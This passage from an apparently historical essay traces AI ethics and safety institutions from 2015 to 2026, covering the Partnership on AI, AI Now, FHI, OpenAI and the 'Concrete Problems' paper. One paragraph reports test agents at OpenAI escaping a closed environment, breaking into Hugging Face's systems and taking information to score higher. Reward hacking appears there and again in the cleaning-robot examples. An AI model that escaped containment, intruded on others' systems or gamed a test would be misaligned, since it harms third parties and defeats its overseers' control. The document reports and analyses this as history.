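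| 7 | Make AI systems "understandable and interpretable by people" | Indirect |
| 8 | Build cooperation, trust and openness among AI researchers | Indirect |

"Secure constraints" could mean containment of a machine more capable than its guards, which the 2015 research agenda had discussed, or equally a speed limit on a delivery robot. Interpretability could help people notice that a machine is pursuing the wrong goal, but the seventh tenet gives its purpose as "explaining the technology". Cooperation might make it easier for rival companies to agree on precautions, though the eighth tenet doesn't mention any. No tenet refers to superintelligence or to people's ability to correct or stop a machine. The 2015 open letter had been just as vague, and vague wording was probably the easiest for a group that included both LeCun and Amodei to accept.

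The concern is easier to find in PAI's *About Us*. The first goal listed there includes best practices for the "containment" of AI, alongside safety and robustness. Under collaboration between people and machines, PAI also called for research on "enabling AI systems to work with people to resolve uncertainties about human goals". This nearly describes the assistance game that Russell's group published the same year. PAI listed it with systems that help doctors make diagnoses and drivers avoid crashes, and did not connect it with keeping control of more capable machines.

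### Safety as one subject among several

PAI divided its work into seven "thematic pillars": safety-critical AI, fairness, collaboration between people and AI, labour, AI's influence on society, social good, and special initiatives. Data & Society (2017), a research institute, listed them in this order when it joined PAI in May 2017.

Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people, and PAI's examples were healthcare and transportation. The term focuses attention on where people use a system, whereas loss-of-control risk depends mainly on what the system can do. A very capable program that writes software in an office could be dangerous without being safety-critical in the usual sense.

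In 2018 PAI turned some of the pillars into working groups. The first three, on labour, fairness and safety, involved more than 150 people, according to PAI's *Working Group Charters*. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft led the safety group. A fourth group covered AI's influence on society. None of the four was devoted to social good, which remained a theme.

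PAI's charter *Safety-Critical AI* calls safety "an urgent short-term question" for fields such as medicine and "also a pressing longer-term question" as AI becomes more capable. It asks who decides what counts as safe, how developers choose the values they build into a system, and how to measure success. It sets out plans to produce guidelines, datasets, tests and competitions, but does not discuss machines that resist correction. The safety programme's best-known products up to 2021 were a test environment called SafeLife, a database of AI failures and a set of recommendations on publishing research.

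### SafeLife

PAI released SafeLife in December 2019 to study unwanted side effects. PAI's *Introducing SafeLife* gives the example of a coffee-fetching robot whose owner doesn't want it to step on the cat, rob the local grocer or crash the stock market to bring down the price of beans. Researchers have looked for a general penalty that discourages unnecessary changes to the world, instead of trying to list every forbidden act.

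SafeLife is based on the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate, travel or generate new patterns forever. PAI's researchers added a player that can move, create cells and destroy them. The player earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells, and a safe player leaves green and yellow patterns alone.

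The researchers trained programs by trial and error, with and without a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. They then tested the programs on 100 fixed levels for each task.

| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a still board | Builds them but damages green patterns nearby | Spares the green patterns but wanders around without finishing |
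| Remove red cells from a still board | Destroys much of the level as well | Removes most of the red cells slowly, without harming the green ones |
| Remove red cells from a changing board | Ignores the yellow patterns, removes the red cells and leaves | First destroys the source of the yellow patterns, then fails to remove the red cells safely |
| Find the exit from a maze | Gets out, but breaks fragile patterns on the way | Cannot find the exit and is not much safer |

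The penalty makes sense on a still board, where the program causes every change. On a changing board, the program also loses points for changes it did not cause, so it learns to prevent them. The researchers had chosen a crude penalty partly to expose this problem, and they named two more promising ones. One penalises a program for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied this method to large random environments based on the Game of Life, using just one randomly generated extra goal. The program completed its task and avoided many side effects.

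Such a penalty might also discourage a much more capable machine from acquiring resources it does not need, which was one of the worries in the 2015 agenda. But the SafeLife tests address only part of the loss-of-control problem, because no person in SafeLife tries to correct the player or switch it off.

### A record of failures

In November 2020 PAI launched the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor, who led the project, took aviation as one of his models. An aviation accident involves death or substantial damage, while an incident only makes an accident much more likely, as when a crew quickly puts out a cockpit fire. Investigators learn from both, and McGregor wrote in PAI's *When AI Systems Fail* that decades of resulting improvements had cut deaths eightyfold since 1970. AI developers had no comparable record and kept repeating one another's mistakes.

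The database began with 1,174 articles about 77 incidents, according to *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*. In one incident, a social network translated a man's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested him. In another, a system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after it detected her picture on the side of a bus. An engineer working on a self-driving car could learn from the bus case to include pictures of people in safety tests.

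The database mostly covers near-term concerns, because it records only what has already happened. Aviation became safer because investigators could use each failure to improve the next aircraft. If deploying a superintelligent machine is irreversible, as Dafoe and Russell feared, nobody could learn from the first accident. Records of smaller failures could still give early warning, and some people who studied long-term risk saw value in them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about uncontrollable AI, and Catherine Olsson of Open Philanthropy contributed lists of incidents.

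### Publishing risky research

AI researchers usually publish their methods, which anyone can then use. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it worried about misuse. The following year NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. PAI held meetings on the subject for two years and published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021).

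- Researchers should state what a paper contributes, why they did the work, what might follow from it and how much computing power they used.
- They should make discussion of possible consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review these consequences early, before a project is ready for publication.
- They should also praise researchers who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review.
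- They should set up a separate process for reviewing risky papers.

PAI's examples of harm included fake videos, surveillance and programs that claim to predict a person's sexual orientation from a photograph. Its definition also covered accidents and unintended consequences, so a reviewer could apply the same process to research that made loss of control more likely. But PAI left the hardest question, how to sort research by level of risk, for later work. It did not propose rules for releasing products, so a company that built a dangerous system and published nothing about it would have had little to do under the recommendations. PAI warned that the recommendations might create a false sense of security.

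### Documenting AI systems

PAI's work on fairness and transparency led to a larger practical project, ABOUT ML, which it announced in 2019 to get developers to document their machine learning systems in a standard way. Several groups had already proposed formats. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected, and a model card describes what a trained system is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Hanna Wallach, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others who had worked on these formats wanted a broader organisation to continue the work, according to PAI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*. IBM researchers brought a third format, and Horvitz argued for combining them.

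Raji and Yang (2019) argued in *ABOUT ML* for a common documentation standard and for consulting a wide range of people about it. PAI published a fuller reference document in 2021. Such documentation could help a hospital discover that a developer had tested a diagnostic program mainly on men. It is less useful against dangers the developer has not noticed, and PAI could not require anyone to write it.

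### Predicting who will reoffend

PAI's most detailed work on a near-term concern was about software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. In 2018 California passed a law, S.B. 10, to abolish cash bail and rely more on such tools. PAI responded in April 2019 with its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, to which 30 to 40 member organisations contributed.

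The contributors distinguished accuracy from validity. A tool is accurate if it predicts well on data similar to what its developers used to build it, and valid if its scores mean what people take them to mean in the real world. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit crimes at the same rate, but police patrol one more heavily and make twice as many arrests there. A tool trained on arrest records may predict future arrests accurately and still make residents of the more heavily patrolled neighbourhood look more dangerous than they are.

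Even a valid tool scores an individual by the behaviour of similar people. In *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, the court noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest could score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. It barred judges from treating such scores as decisive.

PAI also asked what courts should compare a tool with. A tool might be fairer than the judges it assists but worse than a different reform, such as one that achieves the same aims at lower cost and with less risk to civil rights. Participants widely considered the comparison with other reforms the right one. It allows for the possibility that a court should not buy a tool at all.

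PAI set ten requirements covering bias, how people use the scores, and public accountability. They included showing judges the margin of error, training them to interpret it, and letting outside researchers examine the software. No available tool met the requirements, according to VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI*. PAI concluded that courts should not detain anyone based on a score without an individual hearing, although they might use scores to release more people automatically. Nearly all the experts it consulted agreed that existing tools could not justify detention without a hearing, but they disagreed about whether better ones ever could.

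Arnold Ventures, which had helped to introduce pretrial risk assessments, endorsed the principles within days in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). In 2020 PAI took a firmer position on one tool, PATTERN, arguing that federal prisons should not use it to decide whom to release during the pandemic.

### The charge that PAI served the companies

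In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, criticised PAI's work on risk assessment. Ochigame argued that governments could leave a technology unregulated, require modest technical changes, or restrict or ban it. Companies could accept the first two, Ochigame wrote, and talk of "ethical AI" helped them resist the third by presenting social problems as technical ones. Microsoft, for example, lobbied for tests of bias in facial recognition while several cities were banning their own agencies from using it.

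The Media Lab was a PAI member, so Ochigame could describe the process from the inside. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement to California's Judicial Council about S.B. 10, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft made the tools look acceptable by treating bias as something better data could fix. Groups campaigning against jail expansion rejected the tools altogether. One colleague wrote that no nonprofit "has any power in PAI". The four urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to leave PAI. Ito complained privately that PAI watered down their criticism, but the lab remained a member.

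Ochigame wrote that Ito and Suleyman discussed in January 2019 how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had started with better intentions. Neither replied to requests for comment.

The emails are good evidence that some members felt powerless. They also show PAI's staff trying to influence legislation, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the founders' promise not to lobby. PAI said it only served as a resource for policymakers, and Ochigame accepted that its activities might not legally count as lobbying.

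The evidence that companies weakened the statement to protect their profits is weaker. As Ochigame pointed out, none of the major companies in PAI sold pretrial risk tools, so they had little to lose. In its April 2019 report, PAI also went beyond technical fixes by recommending a comparison of the tools with other reforms. Facial recognition is a better test of the charge, because Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known vendors. PAI published an explanation of the technology in 2020 but took no position on whether anybody should use it, even though the ACLU and other members supported bans.

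Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned that October, about a year after joining. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI. It had not found that PAI changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so deeply that their joint publications were of little use to Access Now, which wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric mass surveillance. It preferred firm prohibitions and human rights assessments to approaches based on ethics or risk.

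These are separate complaints. If companies ignored PAI's recommendations, it needed more influence over them, but that would not have helped if its members could not agree on a ban, because PAI had no common position to promote. The second problem follows from PAI's design, since an organisation that includes both the sellers of a technology and the people who want to prohibit it will struggle to say anything definite about it.

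Lyons replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that PAI had been running programmes for only two years and that changing an industry takes time. She said PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect and was not always in the best position to take a stance. As evidence of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a fake-video detection competition that PAI oversaw. She also said that work on fairness had changed how some companies dealt with the issue internally, but she declined to name them, so outsiders could not check the claim. PAI also seldom disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers.

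Better evidence came later, though most of it is from PAI's own history, *Progress Through Partnership*. In 2022 DeepMind adopted PAI's 2021 recommendations on the treatment of workers who label data for AI systems. The same year Meta, formerly Facebook, cited PAI's publication recommendations when it released its language model OPT-175B. PAI also credits conversations at its 2019 members' meeting with inspiring a coalition that develops ways to record where images and videos come from.

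DeepMind's decision is the clearest case of a member changing its conduct. Meta's citation shows that its researchers knew the recommendations, but not that the recommendations changed how they released the model. Amazon and Microsoft took a much more costly step in June 2020 when they suspended sales of facial recognition to American police, but they did so during the largest protests in the country's history, while PAI remained neutral.

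## AI Now, OpenAI and other institutions founded between 2015 and 2017

PAI's founding companies also employed some of AI's critics. On 7 July 2016, before the companies announced PAI, Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired AI Now, a symposium at New York University (NYU) on the social and economic effects of AI "in the Near-Term". NYU organised the event with the White House and concentrated on decisions that people would face in the next five to ten years, according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*. Microsoft said in its *Recap* (2016) that it was honoured that Crawford represented it there.

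About 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, then joined a public programme in the evening, according to the AI Now Institute. Their first report followed in September. As Boing Boing (2016) summarised it, AI could increase inequality and make it harder to hold anyone accountable, and only a handful of large organisations could afford to develop it. The report recommended involving marginalised people in overseeing AI and changing American computer-crime and copyright law so that outsiders could audit AI systems. The first AI100 panel had raised the same legal obstacle to audits that month.

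### The argument about a blind spot

In October 2016 Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in *Nature* for attention to AI's near-term effects. They wrote in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) that hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI, but that there was no agreed way to assess its lasting effects on people. One of their examples was the software judges used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones.

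Crawford and Calo thought fear of future machines was distracting researchers from such harms. They also criticised the many researchers who dismissed talk of a singularity because the field was too young, yet supported putting relatively untested systems into important institutions. Horvitz had worried in his memo for AI100 that hospitals were adopting AI too slowly, whereas Crawford and Calo worried that hospitals would adopt it before anyone understood its effects.

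They found value in each of the three usual responses to these problems, but thought that even all three together were not enough.

| Response | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Release a product, follow the rules and fix what people complain about | Google's correction of its offensive image labels | Sustained research on the effects of systems that companies test on the public |
| Find out what future users value and design for it | Focus groups on privacy | Whether anyone should build the system at all |
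| Thought experiments | A superintelligence that destroys humanity, or a driverless car that must choose whom to hit | Wider questions, such as whether to invest in driverless cars or public transport |

Their own proposal, "social-systems analysis", was to consider all the possible effects of a system on everyone involved, from the first idea through to regulation. Their example was a program that predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but its instructions were to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The program was trained on hospital records in which these patients rarely appeared as needing further care, because the hospital automatically sent them to intensive care.

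Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had listed this kind of mistake under "validity" in their 2015 agenda, but Crawford and Calo wanted to look for the remedy in the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that shape patient records. That work requires sociologists and lawyers as well as engineers.

Better engineering would help even less with Crawford and Calo's other main example, an algorithm that police in Chicago used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that it made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime. They suggested asking residents about policing in their neighbourhood, and asking whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

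They offered good evidence that people were neglecting these harms, but much less evidence that fear of superintelligence was the cause. That fear had certainly attracted money. By October 2016, FLI's first grants, CFI's grant and CHAI's founding grant totalled about $28 million, although FLI and CFI spent part of theirs on near-term work. But three months later, a group of donors put $27 million into a single fund devoted mainly to near-term concerns. Public alarm may have increased the total money for studying AI's effects instead of diverting it from one concern to the other.

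Crawford and Calo also said little about what researchers on loss of control were doing. They mentioned a "red button" for stopping an AI system as an example of companies complying with good practice, citing a paper by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how to interrupt a learning machine safely. This research on the off-switch problem came from the side of the debate that Crawford and Calo considered a distraction.

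The distraction argument was still current ten years later. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that talk of AI apocalypse or redemption distracts people from data centres and "AI war machines" while technology executives get extremely rich. Crawford and Calo had been concerned about what researchers overlooked, whereas Lennard criticised the people who ran the companies, several of whom were by then warning about loss of control themselves.

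### AI Now becomes an institute

Crawford and Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at NYU on 15 November 2017 to study bias, civil rights, labour, safety and infrastructure. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, they still had posts at Microsoft and Google. The institute worked with six of NYU's schools and with the ACLU, which also had a seat on PAI's board.

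Luminate, a foundation established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, gave AI Now $1.5 million in 2017, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. *AI Now Institute*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, lists two AI developers, Microsoft Research and DeepMind, among the institute's past funders. InfluenceWatch took its list of donors from AI Now's own website.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) began with a demand that core public agencies stop using "black box" systems in areas such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education. The demand covered both software that agencies wrote themselves and products they licensed from companies. The reason was due process, because people must be able to find out how an agency reached a decision about them to challenge it.

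AI Now left the university in mid-2022 and became independent. It says it no longer accepts corporate money and that its aims include opposing commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. It has also taken up military and security questions. In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced a $2 million grant for AI Now's work on national security and AI, and in May the institute received another $500,000 for research on labour, climate and government, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

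### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

The $27 million fund opened on 10 January 2017. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million each. According to GeekWire, the remaining donors were the Knight Foundation ($5 million), the Hewlett Foundation ($1 million) and the investor James Pallotta ($1 million). Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab hosted the fund.

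According to the Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, the donors wanted to combine the humanities and social sciences with computing and to support research in the public interest. Their examples were loans, news, taxis and other things AI was already affecting, though they did not exclude long-term questions. They also helped AI Now plan its public event in July 2017.

Fox News nevertheless told readers that the donors had pledged the money "to protect humanity from destructive artificial intelligence". The first grants, worth $7.6 million, funded work on the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, and $5.9 million of this went to the two host institutions, according to the MIT Media Lab.

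Near-term researchers also disagreed about methods, as one Media Lab project shows. The Moral Machine website asked people whom a self-driving car should save if it could not save both its passengers and certain pedestrians, and had collected 2.5 million responses by 2017. A few months earlier, Crawford and Calo had criticised this kind of question because it did little to help people understand how safe such cars should be or how they would affect congestion and jobs.

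The fund later became the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, another of AI Now's early donors. The Omidyar Network has since helped found Humanity AI, a group of foundations that plans to spend more than $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security. Humanity AI gave AI Now the $500,000 in May 2026.

### DeepMind Ethics & Society

DeepMind announced a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, on 3 October 2017, after 18 months of preparation. The unit had eight full-time DeepMind employees and expected to have about 25 within a year. The Verge (2017) reported that it also had six unpaid outside fellows, including Nick Bostrom, and planned to work with both AI Now and CFI. It therefore had links to people on both sides of the 2015 debate.

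*Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) starts from the premise that all uses of AI should remain under "meaningful human control". Campaigners against autonomous weapons used the same phrase to mean that a person should decide on each attack. It could also mean that people should always be able to stop a machine, and some of the press understood it that way. A 2017 Phys.org report, *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence*, described the unit as an attempt to ease fears of AI escaping human control.

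Most of its planned research was closer to AI Now's. The unit's leaders, Sean Legassick and Verity Harding, cited Crawford and Calo as well as the journalist Julia Angwin, who had studied racial bias in criminal justice software. According to IBTimes UK, the unit's questions included privacy, the economic effects of automation, AI's morality and values, and the management of AI risk. A separate technical safety team was already responsible for keeping future systems under human control, as DeepMind (2017) explained that December.

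The unit planned to begin publishing in early 2018. DeepMind also donated to both of the unit's intended partners, giving to AI Now and to CFI's worldwide study of stories about AI. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its laboratories, and made the combined company responsible for Google's most advanced models.

### Strategy and governance at Oxford

Bostrom's institute, FHI, had existed since 2005. Its funding changed in 2015, beginning with FLI's grant for the strategy centre it was to share with Cambridge. The money would help make FHI the world's largest research institute working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

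The Future of Life Institute's proposal, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, argued that this work should start early because governments had often made policy for dangerous technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after people had begun to use them. Safety policies for superintelligence might take decades to put into effect, so researchers would need to develop them before anyone could build it. Crawford and Calo also wanted people to study AI before depending on it, but they meant software already used in courtrooms.

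The centre opened in 2016. The next year Allan Dafoe, who had written a reply to Etzioni with Russell, joined FHI to start its Governance of AI Program. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, explains the reasoning behind the program in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Even if somebody worked out how to make advanced AI safe, companies and governments would still have to use the solution, and competition might prevent them from doing so.

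In FHI's mathematical model of that competition, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the first team to build powerful AI wins everything and precautions slow a team down. Each team then has a reason to take fewer precautions than it would working alone, and even a team that would prefer to be careful may conclude that caution only lets a less careful rival win.

Dafoe published a research agenda for AI governance in 2018. The same year, FHI researchers and others wrote a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI, and Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI capabilities. Another group later proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the gains from advanced AI widely instead of leaving them to a few companies. These are mostly long-term concerns, but only some are about loss of control. Open Philanthropy, which also saw its support for CHAI as field-building, became FHI's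 largest donor, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

FHI could not spend much of the second grant. In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. The governance programme left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, which still operates. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

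Sandberg blamed the faculty's bureaucracy, and recalled that receiving one small grant had required 308 emails. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives a more mixed account from other former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before moving to Cambridge, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who left in 2021, told Bostrom in his resignation letter that he had put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. Unlike FHI, the faculty also valued articles in prestigious journals.

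The university would not give Ough a detailed explanation, so the faculty's side is harder to judge. But these accounts agree that FHI and the faculty had fallen out over how to run an institute, and none describes Oxford deciding that AI risk was unimportant.

### OpenAI's founding statement

OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit research company on 11 December 2015. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. They and other donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, Hoffman and Amazon's cloud computing business, committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

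OpenAI belongs at the loss-of-control end of the debate more because of its founders than because of this statement. Musk had paid for FLI's grants, and Altman had called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk. In the statement, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, expected AI eventually to match people at almost every intellectual task. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much such AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase may cover both machines built with the wrong goals and machines used by people with bad intentions. They did not mention superintelligence or machines that resist correction.

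OpenAI's remedy, also very different from FHI's or CHAI's, was to build the technology itself. Sutskever and Brockman argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. In April 2016 it released OpenAI Gym, a set of free tools for training and comparing learning programs. Gym was useful to AI researchers in general and had no particular connection with safety.

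The plan had two problems. The first was the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled, because a well-meaning laboratory is still another competitor and has to keep up with the others to remain a leading one. The second was openness, because publishing can prevent one company from controlling AI but also gives new methods to people who will use them carelessly. Bostrom discussed this conflict in a 2017 paper. OpenAI's founders had noticed the problem with openness. In the version of their announcement that Conn (2015) reposted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch, they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The text on OpenAI's website now omits the word "safely".

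OpenAI became a leading institution but gave up much of the rest of its original plan. It created a for-profit arm in 2019, and it released its GPT-4 model in 2023 without disclosing the model's size or how it was trained.

By July 2026, OpenAI's own systems were providing evidence about loss of control. The company was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents inside a closed environment. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, the agents found a flaw in an internal service, used it to reach the open internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There they obtained information that helped them score higher on the test. Like the robot vacuum cleaner's trick in the 2015 agenda, breaking out was a way to get a better score.

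In August, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed whether its models had become too dangerous, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI. A month later, Altman agreed with Dario Amodei that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

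### Whether the money predicts the position

A breakdown of funding by donor shows little sign that donors' commercial interests decided what these institutions studied. If they had, companies that sold AI would have paid for research on machines of the distant future and avoided research on their own products.

| Donor | Business interest in AI | Near-term work | Loss-of-control work |
|---|---|---|---|
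| Microsoft | Sells AI | AI Now, PAI | Part of PAI's safety programme |
| DeepMind | Builds AI | AI Now, CFI's research on stories, its own ethics unit | Its own technical safety team |
| Elon Musk | Runs a maker of self-driving cars | FLI grants on weapons and legal liability | FHI's strategy centre, other FLI grants, OpenAI |
| Reid Hoffman | Invests in technology | The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | OpenAI |
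| Leverhulme Trust | None | CFI | CFI |

Hoffman is the clearest exception to any simple rule, because he helped fund institutions at opposite ends of the debate within 13 months. AI Now is another exception. Its founders worked for Microsoft and Google, and it took money from Microsoft and DeepMind, but it told public agencies to stop using a kind of product that technology companies sold. Rodrigo Ochigame's charge that companies used PAI to resist bans therefore does not easily apply to everything companies funded.

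Donors' beliefs are a better guide. Musk and Open Philanthropy's staff worried about loss of control, and most of their money in this field went to people who shared that worry. But this doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. Bostrom, for example, published a paper on the arrival of superintelligence in 1998, years before FHI existed.

In FHI's early years, donors influenced how its researchers spent their time, even though the researchers' views about AI stayed much the same. Until about 2015 the institute was short of unrestricted funds, so they worked on the ethics of human enhancement for the European Union and on the risks of shared catastrophe models for the insurer Amlin. Sandberg recalled that they sometimes had to study less relevant subjects to pay the bills. A linked programme at Oxford produced one of the best-known near-term results of the decade, Carl Frey and Michael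 Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of jobs might be at risk from automation.

In 2017, AI Now addressed its first recommendation to the public agencies that used AI. Since it stopped taking corporate money, it has focused more on the power of the companies. The earlier donations may have made it cautious, but two other changes could also explain the shift. Crawford and Whittaker, who had worked for two of those companies, had handed over the leadership to Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, and the companies had become much more powerful.

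## Attempts to join near-term and long-term research, 2018–2025

Several researchers, some of them at the new centres, argued that nobody had to choose between the two sides of the 2015 debate, because near-term and long-term concerns had too much in common to be studied separately. Critics answered that the two sides wanted different things and that talk of common ground hid this. By 2025, other researchers had begun to measure how far apart the sides were.

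### Accidents without superintelligence

An early attempt was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and four other engineers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They recast the danger of runaway machines as a problem of accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer has a task in mind but the system that carries it out produces harmful and unexpected results. They thought researchers could discuss such accidents without mentioning superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios often led to vague speculation. They listed five problems that researchers could already study by experiment, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

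| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | The system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose | Disables its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot check the system's work often enough | Must tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without always asking |
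| Safe exploration | The system tries something disastrous while learning | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions that were absent from its training | Uses office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects, for example, are hard to define mathematically. Amodei and colleagues predicted that a robot penalised for every change to a room would also resist changes made by anyone else, a flaw that SafeLife later exposed. A better method compares the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still. But standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

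Another approach is to discourage the robot from gaining influence it doesn't need, as it would if it carried a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One measure of influence, called empowerment, is the amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can transmit to its surroundings. A robot that can either press a button or leave it alone has one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. If somebody writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is as high as possible, even if its actions affect nothing else. A penalty on empowerment could even lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

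"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described five problems that a researcher could work on without having an opinion about superintelligence. In an August 2016 interview, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, said the problems mattered for both present and future systems, so the distinction between near and long term was unnecessary. He also said that people on both sides had praised the paper. Reward hacking, one of the five problems, also describes what OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

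But the paper connected long-term concerns with only some of the near-term ones. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but they treated it as separate from work on accidents. They defined an accident as something the designer did not want, which excludes a surveillance system that tracks dissidents as its owner intends, or a program that a company sells knowing that it is unfair. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and looks at aspects of each case that the original framework neglects.

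### Proposals for bringing the two sides together

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wanted to divide the factions differently. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he called the existing factions "presentists" and "futurists". Most AI researchers were presentists. They preferred work they could test, and some feared that talk of human-level AI would make them less respectable. Futurists either dreamed of building such AI or wanted to do whatever would most affect the distant future.

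Baum noticed that both sides could start from the moral principle that all lives count equally. By that principle, racial bias in criminal sentencing is wrong. But future people may greatly outnumber the living, and if their lives count equally too, preventing a catastrophe that would affect all of them may seem much more important than reducing bias today.

Instead of settling this, Baum proposed a different division. "Societalists" would develop AI for the good of society, and "intellectualists" would develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could then work together in three ways:

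- They could make it normal for AI researchers to consider the effects of their work. Baum expected such a norm to last, so that today's near-term researchers would turn to more advanced AI when it arrived.
- They could do technical research that applies to any AI, such as the work on accidents.
- They could bring people who understand AI into government, where they would gain experience on near-term issues before dealing with harder ones.

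Baum also hoped that some near-term researchers would start to consider future generations and take up long-term concerns. A presentist might reasonably see this as an attempt to recruit presentists rather than to reconcile the two groups. The new division also has no obvious place for companies that build AI mainly for profit, although companies, rather than academics motivated by curiosity, went on to build the most capable systems.

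Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at CFI, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that each side had practical reasons to pay attention to the other. They said people with long-term concerns should care about today's policies, research directions and working relationships, because these could affect what happens when AI is much more capable. People with near-term concerns could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

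They still had to classify each issue as near-term or long-term, which was not easy. According to a summary by Bowdoin College, they listed large-scale job losses among the long-term issues, whereas Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had put automation and jobs in the short-term half of their agenda.

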